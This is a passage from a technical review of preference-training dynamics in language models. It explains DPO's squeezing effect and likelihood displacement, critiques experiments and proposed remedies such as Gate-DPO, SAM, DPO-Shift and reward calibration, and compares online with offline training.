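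To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model each chosen answer token by token (teacher forcing) and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, more than the chosen answer's log-probability rose during SFT. If the answers were 100 tokens long, the typical probability of the most likely token would have risen from 32% to 53%.

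Each token in the greedy continuation is the model's most likely next token given the preceding words of the chosen answer, rather than the preceding greedy tokens, so the continuation isn't an answer the model would write. The most likely token at a position can also change during training. The result shows that next-token predictions became more peaked along the chosen answers, but it doesn't identify any complete answer that gained the missing probability.

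The decline was faster when the model had ten epochs of SFT before DPO than when it had one or none. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the model's predictions being more peaked and the rejected answers being less likely, both of which should strengthen squeezing. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Squeezing can happen even when the chosen answer doesn't become less likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO can move probability to a third, non-preferred answer that was likely from the start. In its experiment, the chosen answers and this third answer became more likely, while the rejected answers became less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added an SFT term to DPO and found that the reward implied by the model's probabilities fell to −14.2 for rejected answers but stayed near zero for chosen ones. The paper interprets this as consistent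 with squeezing, but these rewards alone can't confirm it because they don't show whether any other answer became more likely.

### Training on rejected answers first

If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely answers, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland tested this with Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They trained two models with SFT for two epochs, one on just the chosen answers, as is usual, and the other on both the chosen and the rejected answers. They then ran identical DPO on both models.

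The probabilities changed as predicted. In the model trained on both kinds of answer, the probabilities of other texts fell more slowly, and the greedy continuation ended at a lower probability than in the other model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to about 1,000 test prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained on both kinds of answer.

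| DPO epochs | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the model trained on rejected answers did slightly worse, as one would expect. After four epochs of DPO, both judges clearly preferred it. After two, Claude's preference was within the range of chance, given a standard error of about 0.016.

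This is the most direct test of the proposed cause, but the extra SFT changed more than the probability of the rejected answers. It doubled the number of answers in the SFT data and produced a different reference model for DPO. A control model with the same amount of extra SFT on other reasonable answers would have helped separate these effects. The judges also did not compare degenerate answers, such as those that repeat the same phrase, so the win rates exclude the failures that squeezing should cause most directly.

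Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the comparison with Pythia-410M and got a less encouraging result. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 12.2 when SFT included the rejected answers and by 11.9 when it did not. The log-probability of unrelated texts fell by 20.3 when the rejected answers were included, compared with 27.6 when they were not. Including the rejected answers in SFT may therefore protect other texts but not the chosen answers. The figures for the run that included them are slightly inconsistent, since the reported changes for chosen and rejected answers imply that the margin grew by 11.1, but the paper gives 8.9.

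### Curvature and sharpness-aware minimisation

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trace squeezing to the curvature of the loss. They use the same simplified classifier and follow the residual (the predicted probabilities minus the label). In each direction of the logit space, one small step multiplies the residual by approximately

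1 − η × μ × λ

where η is the learning rate, μ is the squared length of the feature vector and λ is the curvature in that direction. A positive update shrinks the residual. They represent a negative update by a negative η, which makes the factor larger than 1, so the residual grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is highest.

Because the label is fixed, a change in the residual is the same thing as a change in the probabilities. The curvature account therefore largely describes the same softmax step in different coordinates. Its main contribution is to suggest a remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Before each update, this existing method moves the parameters a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. SAM changes the factor to

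1 − η × μ × (λ + s × λ²)

where s is proportional to ρ. For a negative η, a negative s slows the growth. DPO code normally keeps the learning rate positive and reverses the sign of the rejected answer's term instead, so the corresponding ρ is positive.

In the four-answer example with μ = 1 and s = −1, pushing down D raises A to 0.78 instead of 0.81 and leaves B at 0.16 instead of 0.14. SAM therefore weakens the squeezing but doesn't remove it.

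Full SAM nearly doubles training time, so Luo and colleagues apply the perturbation only to the output layer, which adds 2–3% to training time. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this version raised the probability of chosen answers, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones, and stopped the most confident responses from becoming more probable. It also improved the models' answers, according to automatic judges. The first four rows of the table are for Pythia-2.8B and the last two are for Mistral-7B.

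| Win rate (%) | DPO | DPO with SAM on the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, against the SFT model | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| HH-RLHF, against the chosen answers | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| TL;DR summaries, against the SFT model | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR summaries, against the chosen answers | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 23.1 |

These gains depend on the choice of ρ. Luo and colleagues report results for four values of ρ on Pythia-2.8B. Only 0.0001 improved all four of the model's win rates over plain DPO, and 0.01 lowered all four.

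It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from weaker squeezing, because SAM often helps models generalise in ordinary supervised learning, where there are no rejected answers. For Mistral-7B, it lowered the loss on held-out preference pairs while the training loss hardly changed, which would fit either weaker squeezing or this more general benefit.

A safety test with Gemma-2B-IT is harder to interpret. The model refused 72.3% of harmful test prompts before training, 70.8% after DPO, and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. All three percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 prompts, in which case the two training methods differ by three prompts.

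### Gating the rejected answer

Mouiche and Bahi intervene more directly. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here, s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. It approaches 0.007 as s goes to zero. Training treats the gate as a constant when calculating the gradient, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

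A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and the threshold to 0.005. This detects a few very unlikely tokens that an average might hide. It intervenes much more gently, because its gate never falls below 0.44.

The gate weakens the push on the rejected answer and keeps the push on the chosen answer strong for longer. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer's log-ratio is 0 and the rejected answer's is −20. Standard DPO gives both pushes a weight of 0.012. A gate of 0.08 shrinks the margin that enters the loss from 20 to 1.6, as if the two answers were barely separated. This raises the weight on the chosen answer to 0.046, while the weight on the rejected one falls to less than 0.004. If chosen answers do better under Gate-DPO, this stronger upward push may be part of the reason, along with weaker squeezing.

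The next table shows the changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. It also includes IPO and Cal-DPO, a DPO variant that pulls the implied rewards towards fixed targets.

| Method | Chosen answers | Unrelated texts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO, average probability | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |
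| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.3 | −3.9 | 8.9 |

Gate-DPO prevents most of the damage but produces a smaller margin. Cal-DPO achieves nearly the same result without a gate, and IPO comes fairly close. Their only similarity to Gate-DPO is that they limit how hard training keeps pushing the two answers in a pair apart. Much of the damage under standard DPO may therefore come from its lack of a stopping point, and detecting unlikely answers may be only one of several ways to prevent that damage.

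Squeezing also varied widely between models. On HH-RLHF, the chosen answers fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that size alone doesn't determine the effect. However, DPO apparently changed LLaMA-7B very little, since its rejected answers fell by only 0.9, compared with 10.5 for Qwen1.5-7B. We therefore can't tell from this run whether LLaMA-7B would resist squeezing under stronger training.

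The evidence that gating improves answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers from gated and ungated models on 30 prompts, and the gated models won between 52% and 69% of the comparisons. They won more often than they lost in all 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate, but these results are far from independent because they share the same prompts. With one comparison per prompt, the standard error of a single win rate would be about 9 percentage points. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge that the method still needs to be tested with human judges and on standard benchmarks.

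### A test with images

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, had already used a similar weight when finetuning a model that describes images. This "cooling weight" shrinks the rejected caption's log-ratio when the model gives that caption a low average log-probability per token. They trained two copies of the model on 10,000 image captions, one with standard DPO and one with the cooling weight, and then examined 1,000 other examples.

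After standard DPO, the most likely token often had more than 80% of the probability, compared with 50–60% when the cooling weight was used. Standard DPO also moved the output distribution about three times as far from the starting model as the weighted version did, and its calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.25. This is good evidence that weakening the push on unlikely captions makes next-token predictions less peaked. It also extends the finding from small text models to a much larger model with image input.

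The cooling weight seems to matter less for caption quality. On CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people, the full method scored 142.6. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the score to 141.5, while removing the special SFT stage that came first lowered it to 137.6. That stage is difficult to interpret because the text describes a constraint that keeps rejected captions from becoming too unlikely, but the published formula penalises the model when they become too likely.

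### Repetition and variety in sampled answers

If squeezing makes the most likely tokens even more likely, a model should get stuck repeating phrases more often. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, another repetition is usually the most likely continuation. If each token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.90, the loop continues for another 20 tokens 12% of the time. At 0.98, it does so 67% of the time. A moderate increase in the probability of the most likely tokens could therefore make long repetitions much more common.

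The evidence for this prediction in sampled text is weak. Ren and Sutherland show two repetitive answers and say that such answers were less common after SFT on both chosen and rejected answers, but they don't report how often the repetition occurred. They also cite Holtzman and colleagues (2020) on looping text, but that work predates DPO, and *Antislop* (2025) describes it as a finding about decoding methods that search for the most likely text. Repetition can therefore arise without preference training. Ren's later work also presents the narrowing of the overall distribution as an intuitive expectation.

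Reinforcement learning provides some evidence, at the level of tokens, that pushing down unlikely outputs reduces variety. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that negative updates on unlikely tokens reduce entropy. In an experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, limiting these updates raised entropy, as the calculation predicts. It did not make training more stable, and the paper argues that the rise in entropy drives training to collapse. Pushing down unlikely tokens can apparently be useful, so a fix that simply stops doing this may cause other problems.

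Penalising answers at random doesn't preserve variety either. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) gave every sampled answer a reward of −1. The paper predicts that entropy falls on average, through rare but large drops, even though training penalises the most common answers most often. It reports such drops in its experiment.

The four-answer example shows how this can happen. A is sampled 70% of the time, and pushing it down raises the entropy by 0.13. B, C or D is sampled the other 30% of the time, and pushing the sampled answer down lowers the entropy by between 0.23 and 0.36. Weighted by how often each answer is sampled, the entropy falls by about 0.01 on average.

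*Antislop* cites earlier work in which DPO reduced the variety of sentence structures and word sequences in sampled text. Squeezing could explain this, but so could biased labels or a narrow target distribution. To isolate squeezing, researchers could train on pairs whose rejected answers are equally good and differ only in how likely the model was to write them, then count repeated phrases and distinct answers in the samples. The experiments on SFT with rejected answers and on gating come closest to this, but they measured log-probabilities and win rates instead of variety.

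## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer even as the loss falls. Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement. They define it over a whole dataset, as when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the problem and says that DPO tends to take the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers to zero.

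The loss allows the preferred answer's probability to fall, but that doesn't explain why this is so common, since every update also pushes that probability up. The leading explanation is that this push interferes with the one lowering the rejected answer's probability, because similar answers depend on the same parameters.

### Overlapping gradients

Let A be the chosen answer and B the rejected one. The gradient s_A is the direction in parameter space that raises log π(A) fastest, and s_B does the same for log π(B). An update on the pair moves the parameters along

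d_A × s_A − d_B × s_B

where d_A and d_B are the weights that the loss puts on the two answers. In DPO, the two weights are equal. Chen and colleagues calculate how fast each log-probability changes by taking the inner product of its gradient with this movement:

change in log π(A) = d_A × ‖s_A‖² − d_B × ⟨s_A, s_B⟩

change in log π(B) = d_A × ⟨s_A, s_B⟩ − d_B × ‖s_B‖²

Here ‖s_A‖ is the length of s_A, and ⟨s_A, s_B⟩ is the inner product, which equals ‖s_A‖ × ‖s_B‖ × ρ. The cosine ρ is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When ρ is positive, making B less likely also makes A less likely, and making A more likely also makes B more likely. Chen and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, following Yuan and colleagues (2025).

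Suppose both weights are 1, ρ is 0.8, and the gradients of A and B have lengths 1 and 1.5. The inner product is 1.2. The chosen answer then changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one at 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both become less likely, but the margin still grows at a rate of 0.85, so the loss falls.

With equal weights, the chosen answer becomes less likely only if ρ × ‖s_B‖ is greater than ‖s_A‖. Since ρ is at most 1, overlap can cause this only when the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. It can be longer when the rejected answer has more tokens, or when the model gives those tokens lower probabilities, which makes the residuals larger. DPO lowers the probabilities of rejected tokens, so the condition may become easier to meet as training continues. That would fit Ren and Sutherland's finding that the probability of chosen answers often rose at first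 and fell later.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap for a Llama 3-8B model after supervised finetuning, using test pairs from UltraFeedback. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. For about 18%, it exceeded the squared length of s_B, so an update with equal weights would have raised the rejected answer too. But on average, the inner product was at most about a fifth of that squared length. Unless the chosen answers' gradients were much shorter than the rejected ones', the first update on a pair would, on average, have raised that pair's chosen answer. Displacement would then have to come from later updates or from training on other pairs.

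### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues ask which weights would lower the rejected answer without lowering the chosen one. If ρ is positive, the first equation is at least zero when

d_A / d_B ≥ ρ × ‖s_B‖ / ‖s_A‖

and the second is at most zero when

d_A / d_B ≤ (1/ρ) × ‖s_B‖ / ‖s_A‖

The range between these limits is called the disentanglement band. Both answers become less likely if the ratio is below the band, and more likely if it is above. In the example, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's ratio of 1 is below it.

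The upper limit is 1/ρ² times the lower one, so the band narrows as the answers become more alike. The limits differ by a factor of 4 at ρ = 0.5 and by only 11% at ρ = 0.95. A ratio of ‖s_B‖ / ‖s_A‖, which is 1.5 in the example, can be multiplied or divided by the largest factor without leaving the band.

On Pythia-2.8B, DPO and IPO often fell below the band. CPO, which adds an SFT term for the chosen answer, tended to end up above it. DIL-BCE, which computes each answer's weight from its own log-ratio, stayed inside. DIL-BCE pushes the rejected answer down less as that answer becomes less likely, whereas DPO's push weakens only as the margin grows.

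### Token and hidden embeddings

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the model's last layer, which represents the text so far as a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has its own vector W_z, the unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of W_z and h. If the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B are single tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities is ⟨W_A − W_B, h⟩. Training increases this difference partly by moving h in the direction W_A − W_B, which changes every token's logit in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_A − W_B⟩.

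An invented example shows how training can make the preferred answer less likely. Each unembedding has two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. The preferred answer, "No", has the unembedding (−4, 0), and the rejected answer, "Never", has (−6, 2). Training moves h along the difference, (−4, 0) − (−6, 2) = (2, −2), here by 0.125 times that vector.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability |
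|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (4, 0) | +1 | 0.10 → 0.51 |
| No (chosen) | (−4, 0) | −1 | 0.60 → 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | (−6, 2) | −2 | 0.30 → 0.08 |

"Never" is a stronger refusal than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards agreement. Training also changes the unembeddings, which makes "No" more likely, but in this example its probability would only end at 0.43 instead of 0.41.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked models whether they would make a given statement. After one epoch of SFT, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over up to ten prompts.

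| Model | Preference | Chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
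| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the table, for Llama-3-8B, was benign, because "Yes" lost probability to versions of the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. Probability shifted to answers with the opposite meaning only when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

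The step-by-step results for OLMo-1B make these falls look less alarming. When "Yes" was the preferred token, its probability rose from about 0.09 to 0.96 in the first five steps, then fell to 0.27 by step 100. It ended higher than it started, so this isn't displacement under the paper's own before-and-after definition. When "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 in the first five steps. But by step 25 nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" with a space in front, so the reversal of meaning was temporary.

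The experiment rules out some explanations. Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, large datasets, long answers or the SFT stage, but the preferred answer's probability fell sharply even in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair of single-token answers. It also fell sharply without SFT, from 0.99 to almost zero for "Sure" in Llama-3-8B.

Additional pairs can still make displacement worse. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues derive how training on one prompt affects another. Suppose the chosen answer to the current prompt is "Yes", and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 30% and "Maybe" 10% on that prompt. If another prompt's pair prefers "Sure" to "Maybe" and the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, training on that pair pushes down the probability of "Yes" in proportion to the 20-point difference. This happens even though the two preferences don't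 contradict each other, because "Sure" competes with "Yes" for probability.

### The CHES score

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every token matter. Razin and colleagues combine them in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_A, H_B⟩ − ‖H_A‖²

H_A is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings before each token of the chosen answer, and H_B is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula has the same form as the equation for the chosen answer under equal weights, with the sign reversed and summed embeddings in place of gradients. If H_A and H_B have lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, the score is 0.2.

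The full theory gives each product of embeddings its own coefficient, which can be negative. CHES sets every coefficient to one, although not all were positive in the models and datasets tested (the average was about 69% or more). Razin and colleagues therefore checked the score empirically. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Neither the edit distance between the answers nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted these drops.

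Part of the score's success may come from length. Hidden embeddings of different answers usually have positive inner products, so a rejected answer with more tokens tends to raise the score. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues did not report how well the length difference alone predicts displacement. To filter pairs, they use a version of the score that divides by the answers' lengths.

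### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If a pair had one of each, the refusal became the preferred answer. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most of the prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

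After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. No label favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. Breaking the ties at random produced similar results, so a bias in the reward model can't be the cause either. This is good evidence that updates can produce side effects that the labels don't reward.

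It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. For these runs, Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments. They also trained only on unsafe prompts, whereas a developer would normally mix in other data. They do not claim that displacement is always catastrophic.

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, most of which should contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. By the published settings, though, this was only about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so the filtered run would have made one update, compared with about a dozen on the full data. A run on 18 random pairs would have shown how much of the filtering's benefit came from the shorter training. Training on pairs of human-labelled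 refusals and non-refusals from other models also avoided displacement, but that run used a fifth of the learning rate.

### How displacement differs from squeezing

Displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The squeezing effect describes where probability goes when training pushes down an unlikely answer. Either can occur without the other, so Mouiche and Bahi treat squeezing and a fall in both answers' probabilities as separate patterns. They add a third, "valley collapse", in which texts that were already unlikely lose a disproportionate amount of probability.

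Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing causes displacement. Razin and colleagues show that it can't do so in the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the answers are single tokens and h is fixed. In that model, log π(A) changes in proportion to

1 − π(A) + π(B)

which is never negative. The push on the chosen answer always outweighs the squeezing from the push on the rejected one. For the chosen answer to fall, the hidden embeddings must change too.

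Squeezing may still contribute in a real language model, because the two pushes no longer cancel once the answers diverge. Shared parameters can then make predictions more peaked in the chosen answer's contexts too, which lowers the probability of its tokens unless they were already the most likely ones. Both accounts therefore need overlap between the answers, and both predict that a weaker push on the rejected answer will help. Chen and colleagues also say that the drag term explains the squeezing effect, but their equations cover only two answers, so they can't show which other answer gains probability.

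The squeezing and embedding accounts differ on which pairs are likely to lower the preferred answer's probability. Squeezing should be worst when the rejected answer is very unlikely, as in many off-policy pairs. Under the embedding account, a drop is expected when the two answers are similar, even if the model would readily write both. The refusal experiment fits the embedding account better, because the model had written the answers itself and most pairs contained two refusals.

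Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, look for the cause in the DPO loss, which they rewrite as two terms. The first raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often it beats other answers. The second penalises differences between the answers' log-ratios, whichever answer is preferred. Ordinary DPO calculates the second term only within labelled pairs, so both answers can become less likely relative to all other text without increasing the loss.

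PRO treats all unlabelled answers as one extra answer, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. The optimum of the full loss multiplies the probability of every unlabelled answer by the same constant, that of a chosen answer by a larger factor, and that of a rejected answer by a smaller one. If a prompt has just one pair, the chosen answer must become more likely, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. This adds to the gradient-based account, in which overlap pushes the chosen answer's probability down, by explaining why a loss that lacks the penalty doesn't bring it back up.

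### Changing the weights

Most remedies keep the data and change the balance between raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected answer's. CPO and several related losses add an SFT term, which raises the chosen answer's weight by a constant. DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty inside the DPO loss that applies only while the chosen answer is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number f below 1, which makes the chosen answer's weight 1/f times the rejected answer's. Reward calibration (Chen and colleagues) estimates both gradient lengths during training and rescales the weights to stay near the centre of the band.

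The next table applies these changes to the earlier example at the first training step, with β = 0.1. It scales the weights so that both DPO weights are 1.

| Method | Ratio of weights | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.14 | −0.94 | +0.80 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 1.25 | +0.04 | −0.60 | +0.64 |
| SFT term, coefficient 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.00 | −0.81 | +0.81 |
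| SFT term, coefficient 0.1 | 3 | +1.80 | +1.35 | +0.45 |
| Reward calibration | 1.5 | +0.24 | −0.37 | +0.61 |

In this example, every method that protects the chosen answer's probability slows the growth of the margin. Yang and colleagues derived the same trade-off for DPO-Shift and found it in experiments, where a smaller f raised the chosen answers' probability but made the model rank fewer test pairs correctly.

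An SFT term also becomes relatively stronger as training proceeds, because the weight DPO gives each pair shrinks as its margin grows, while the SFT term's coefficient stays the same. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues tried three coefficients for the term on each model and kept the best.

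DPO-Shift can protect the chosen answer with a very small change, because it makes the loss respond when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers move together. Suppose both fall by 20. The DPO margin doesn't change, but with f = 0.95 the shifted margin falls by 1 and the loss rises. With f = 1.05 the shifted margin grows by 1, so the joint fall lowers the loss. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 with Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

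The gains in answer quality are modest. Yang and colleagues tested 16 settings of DPO-Shift on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10. For Llama 3-8B, seven settings beat DPO's score of 6.51, and the best scored 6.74. For Qwen 2-7B, three beat DPO's 6.88, and the best scored 7.04. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1. But the judge's prompt in that test included a reference answer from the dataset and an instruction to consider how close each response was to it, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

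Reward calibration has the most striking result, but it is hard to interpret. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. The uncalibrated DPO model had scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks were identical to those of a run with a different loss. That run had scored zero in mathematics, but the DPO model's mathematics scores were normal. The cause is unclear, but calibration mostly repaired a failed run. It changed the average by between −0.05 and +0.39 points for five other losses that had worked properly on Mistral-7B.

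On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's average from 44.8 to 45.3. The clearest gain in chat was for the much weaker Pythia-2.8B, where a judge model preferred answers from the calibrated DPO model to those from the uncalibrated one in 70.6% of comparisons. Calibration adds only about 4% to training time for Mistral-7B because it estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer.

Filtering similar pairs is simpler than reweighting them, but it discards data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs may still contain useful information even when they are unsuitable for a loss based on the margin. For example, two proofs may differ only in the step where one goes wrong, and a developer would want the model to learn that difference. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering improves general instruction following.

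### Does a falling chosen probability harm quality?

A chosen answer can become less likely even if training works perfectly, because the label means only that raters preferred it to one other answer. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and raters compared only the first two and preferred the second. At the optimum with β = 1, the chosen answer's probability falls from 33% to 11%, while the third answer's rises to 84%. Chen and colleagues also concede that preserving the chosen answer isn't always best.

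Making the chosen answers more likely can make the model worse if it can already write better ones. This may be why further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the scores in the Olmo 3 experiment.

The DPO-Shift results also suggest that the chosen answer's probability is a poor measure of quality. With f = 0.95, the chosen test answers had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, so their typical token was about four times as likely. Yet the MT-Bench score at this setting was slightly lower than DPO's for Llama 3-8B (6.44 compared with 6.51) and the same for Qwen 2-7B.

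Displacement is more harmful when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, most texts that could gain probability are wrong. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may explain earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. In open-ended chat, many other answers may be as good as the chosen one, which would explain how DPO can improve a chat model while making the chosen answers in its training data less likely.

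The log-probabilities of the two training answers can't distinguish these cases, because they don't show which answers became more likely. For refusals, a developer can find out by sampling new answers and counting how many comply. For open-ended prompts, Razin and colleagues regard where the probability goes as an open question.

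## What changes when the model learns from its own samples

The squeezing effect is strongest when training pushes down an answer that the model would hardly ever write, and a fixed dataset can contain many such answers. When the model writes the answers itself, each one appears only in proportion to its probability. In the earlier four-answer example, D had a probability of 2%, so training on samples would push it down at most about once in 50 attempts, while a fixed dataset could push it down in every pair. As an answer becomes rarer, it also receives fewer penalties, so training on samples tends to stop lowering its probability at a point where the DPO loss would continue to lower it.

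Ren shows how much damage penalties on unlikely tokens can do. In his experiment, a small model with a 16-token vocabulary predicts each token from the one before it. He drew both the chosen and the rejected sequences uniformly at random, so the labels carried no information. Training on only the chosen sequences made the predictions flatter, but training on both made them sharply peaked, even though the rewards and penalties were equally strong. As the predictions become peaked, the model finds more of the randomly drawn rejected tokens unlikely, and penalizing those tokens sharpens the predictions more strongly. Sampling the answers from the model would weaken this feedback loop, though random penalties on sampled answers can still lower entropy slightly.

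### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Sampling from the model also shows whether its probability has moved to texts outside the dataset. The DPO loss doesn't change when both answers in a pair become less likely by the same factor. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can therefore minimise the loss while putting most of its probability on texts outside the dataset. If that model writes the next batch of answers, most of them will be texts of this kind, and a judge can mark them down.

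Kim and colleagues also calculate that a single DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more comparisons in the data than the current model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins fewer. An answer that wins 70% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the model predicts 80%. The change is proportional to this gap and to how often the answer appears in the data. Answers that never appear, even good ones, get no direct update.

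This result ignores the influence of one answer on another. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as predicted, but a text similar to the chosen answer also became more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers had become less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between answers, which is also a problem for on-policy data. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment used answers the models had written themselves, and training still reduced refusals. On-policy sampling also doesn't correct biased labels or a badly chosen target.

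### Online and offline preference training

Online training generates and judges new answers as the model changes, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. The first controlled comparisons of the two date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Ren cites one by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in which on-policy versions of DPO and similar methods often beat the off-policy versions. He attributes this to weaker squeezing, because the rejected answers in on-policy training are more likely to be ones the model is confident in.

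Squeezing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that online training also outperformed offline training when the loss didn't contrast a chosen answer with a rejected one. They concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. The offline models were better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing good answers.

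Kim and colleagues tested a partial form of online training in 2025. They first trained the supervised version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback. For a second model, they replaced the chosen answers with the best of several samples from the starting model, as scored by a reward model. They then trained the second model further to produce a third, with chosen answers selected from the second model's samples.

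| Comparison | Win rate of the first-named model |
|---|---|
| One round of improved answers against the original data | 52.7% |
| Two rounds against one round | 52.1% |
| Two rounds against the original data | 58.6% |

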